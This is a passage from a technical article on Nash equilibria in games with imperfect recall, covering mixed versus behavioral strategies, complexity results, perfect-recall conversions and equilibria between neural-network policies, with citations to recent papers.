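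The game would have an equilibrium if the shooter could flip a coin beforehand to decide whether to shoot left twice or right twice. Game theorists call such a mixture of deterministic policies a mixed strategy, and a policy that randomizes separately at each information set a behavioral strategy. The two are equally powerful with perfect recall, but with imperfect recall a mixed strategy can coordinate choices that a behavioral strategy can't. Tewolde and colleagues exclude mixed strategies because they would give the player a form of memory.

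Another response is to accept a weaker equilibrium. Suppose each decision point is treated as a separate "self" that takes the others' behaviour as given. Choosing at random everywhere is then stable in the shoot-out, since neither of the shooter's selves can improve the result alone. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, prove that every finite game has an equilibrium of this general kind. Such an equilibrium may be poor, as it is here, where the shooter scores a quarter of the time but would score half the time if both choices changed together.

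The same weakness affects gradient learners. In the three-state game, the slope of each player's reward is zero when both players mix evenly. But with ε = 0.1, the column player loses five times as much at that point as it would with either deterministic policy.

### How hard these equilibria are to find

Tewolde and colleagues prove that deciding whether a game with imperfect recall has a Nash equilibrium in behavioral strategies is Σ₂ᴾ-complete, even if we allow a very small error. The result holds even when the game has two players with opposite rewards and one of them has perfect recall. Roughly, a Σ₂ᴾ problem is to decide whether some choice withstands every possible reply. Computer scientists believe this class contains problems harder than any in NP. By contrast, the yes-or-no version of finding a nearly optimal policy for a single player is NP-complete.

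Games are easier to handle when players lose information only by forgetting their own earlier actions, the case studied in *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (Čermák, Bošanský and Pěchouček, 2016). A player can then compute a best response in polynomial time, and the paper gives an exact condition for an equilibrium to exist. But deciding whether one exists is still NP-hard.

An equilibrium in behavioral strategies exists if each player's reward is concave in that player's own action probabilities, meaning that an average of two policies earns at least the average of their rewards. The shoot-out does not meet this condition, because averaging two policies that score half the time gives one that scores a quarter of the time. According to *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* (2025), checking whether a game with imperfect recall meets the condition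 is computationally hard.

Mixed strategies make the problem somewhat easier. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats a forgetful player as a team whose members share a goal but have different information, as in bridge. A mixed strategy then corresponds to a plan the team agrees on before play. For two such players with opposite rewards, finding the strategy with the best guaranteed result is Δ₂ᴾ-complete for mixed strategies and Σ₂ᴾ-complete for behavioral ones. Every problem in Δ₂ᴾ is also in Σ₂ᴾ, but the reverse is probably false.

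They convert the game into an equivalent one with perfect recall, so that standard methods can solve it. A direct conversion can be enormous, but their compact version has a size of order

|H|(b + 1)^(k+1)

where |H| is the number of nodes in the original tree, b is the largest number of actions at any decision and k measures how much information the player can forget. With three actions, the factor multiplying |H| is 64 for k = 2 but about 4 million for k = 10. In their experiments, the method was much faster than earlier ones when k was low. It assumes that players always know how many moves have taken place, so it doesn't cover absentmindedness, and therefore not the aliased corridor.

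*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares algorithms on 61 single-player test problems, including some about AI systems that must forget private data. Regret matching, which favours the actions the player most regrets not having taken, consistently beat projected gradient descent, often by orders of magnitude. These algorithms look for policies that no small change can improve, so they may miss the best one.

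### Equilibria among neural networks

Neural-network policies usually form coupled sets that aren't convex, so most of Bowling and Veloso's existence results don't apply to them. Some researchers instead make assumptions about the game that guarantee an equilibrium exists. *Learning Closed-Loop Parametric Nash Equilibria of Multi-Agent Collaborative Field Coverage* (2025) does this for an equilibrium defined in terms of the agents' policy parameters, which makes it a restricted equilibrium.

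*DUEL* (2026) trains two networks, a challenger and a solver, against each other. It proves that an equilibrium exists in mixed strategies if the parameters come from compact sets and the reward depends continuously on them. A mixed strategy here is a probability distribution over complete networks, like the coin flip before the three-state game. The result therefore doesn't guarantee that an equilibrium exists between a single challenger and a single solver, the pair that a training run normally produces.

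The proof in *DUEL* also equates the best results that the two players can each guarantee using a single network, but the paper's assumptions don't imply that these results are equal. The three-state game satisfies those assumptions, with one probability as each player's only parameter, yet the row player can guarantee only 0.05 while the column player can't hold its loss below 0.1.

A larger network can sometimes replace a mixture. *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games* (2020) starts with an equilibrium between averages of networks, shows that averages of relatively few networks come close to it, and then replaces each of these smaller averages with a single larger network that computes it. This requires the reward to be linear in each network's outputs when the other network is fixed. The reward in the three-state game isn't linear in the column player's policy because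 the policy also affects which state comes next. Averaging two policies' action probabilities therefore doesn't average their rewards.

Even when an equilibrium exists, training may fail to find it. *Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2025) gives conditions under which two-layer networks that take turns making gradient updates converge to a Nash equilibrium. The networks must be wide enough and start from suitable weights, and the game must have a convex structure hidden by its complicated dependence on the weights. Wider networks are less restricted, but width can't give a game this structure.

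Cooperative games are easier, since an agent that improves its own policy also improves the shared reward. *Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Mean-Field Subsampling* (2026) studies a central agent that can observe at most k of n local agents, all of which share one policy. The central agent and the local agents take turns improving their policies within their restricted classes. The paper proves that this converges to an approximate equilibrium, which may be only a local optimum, as with the pair of agents that never leave the corridor.
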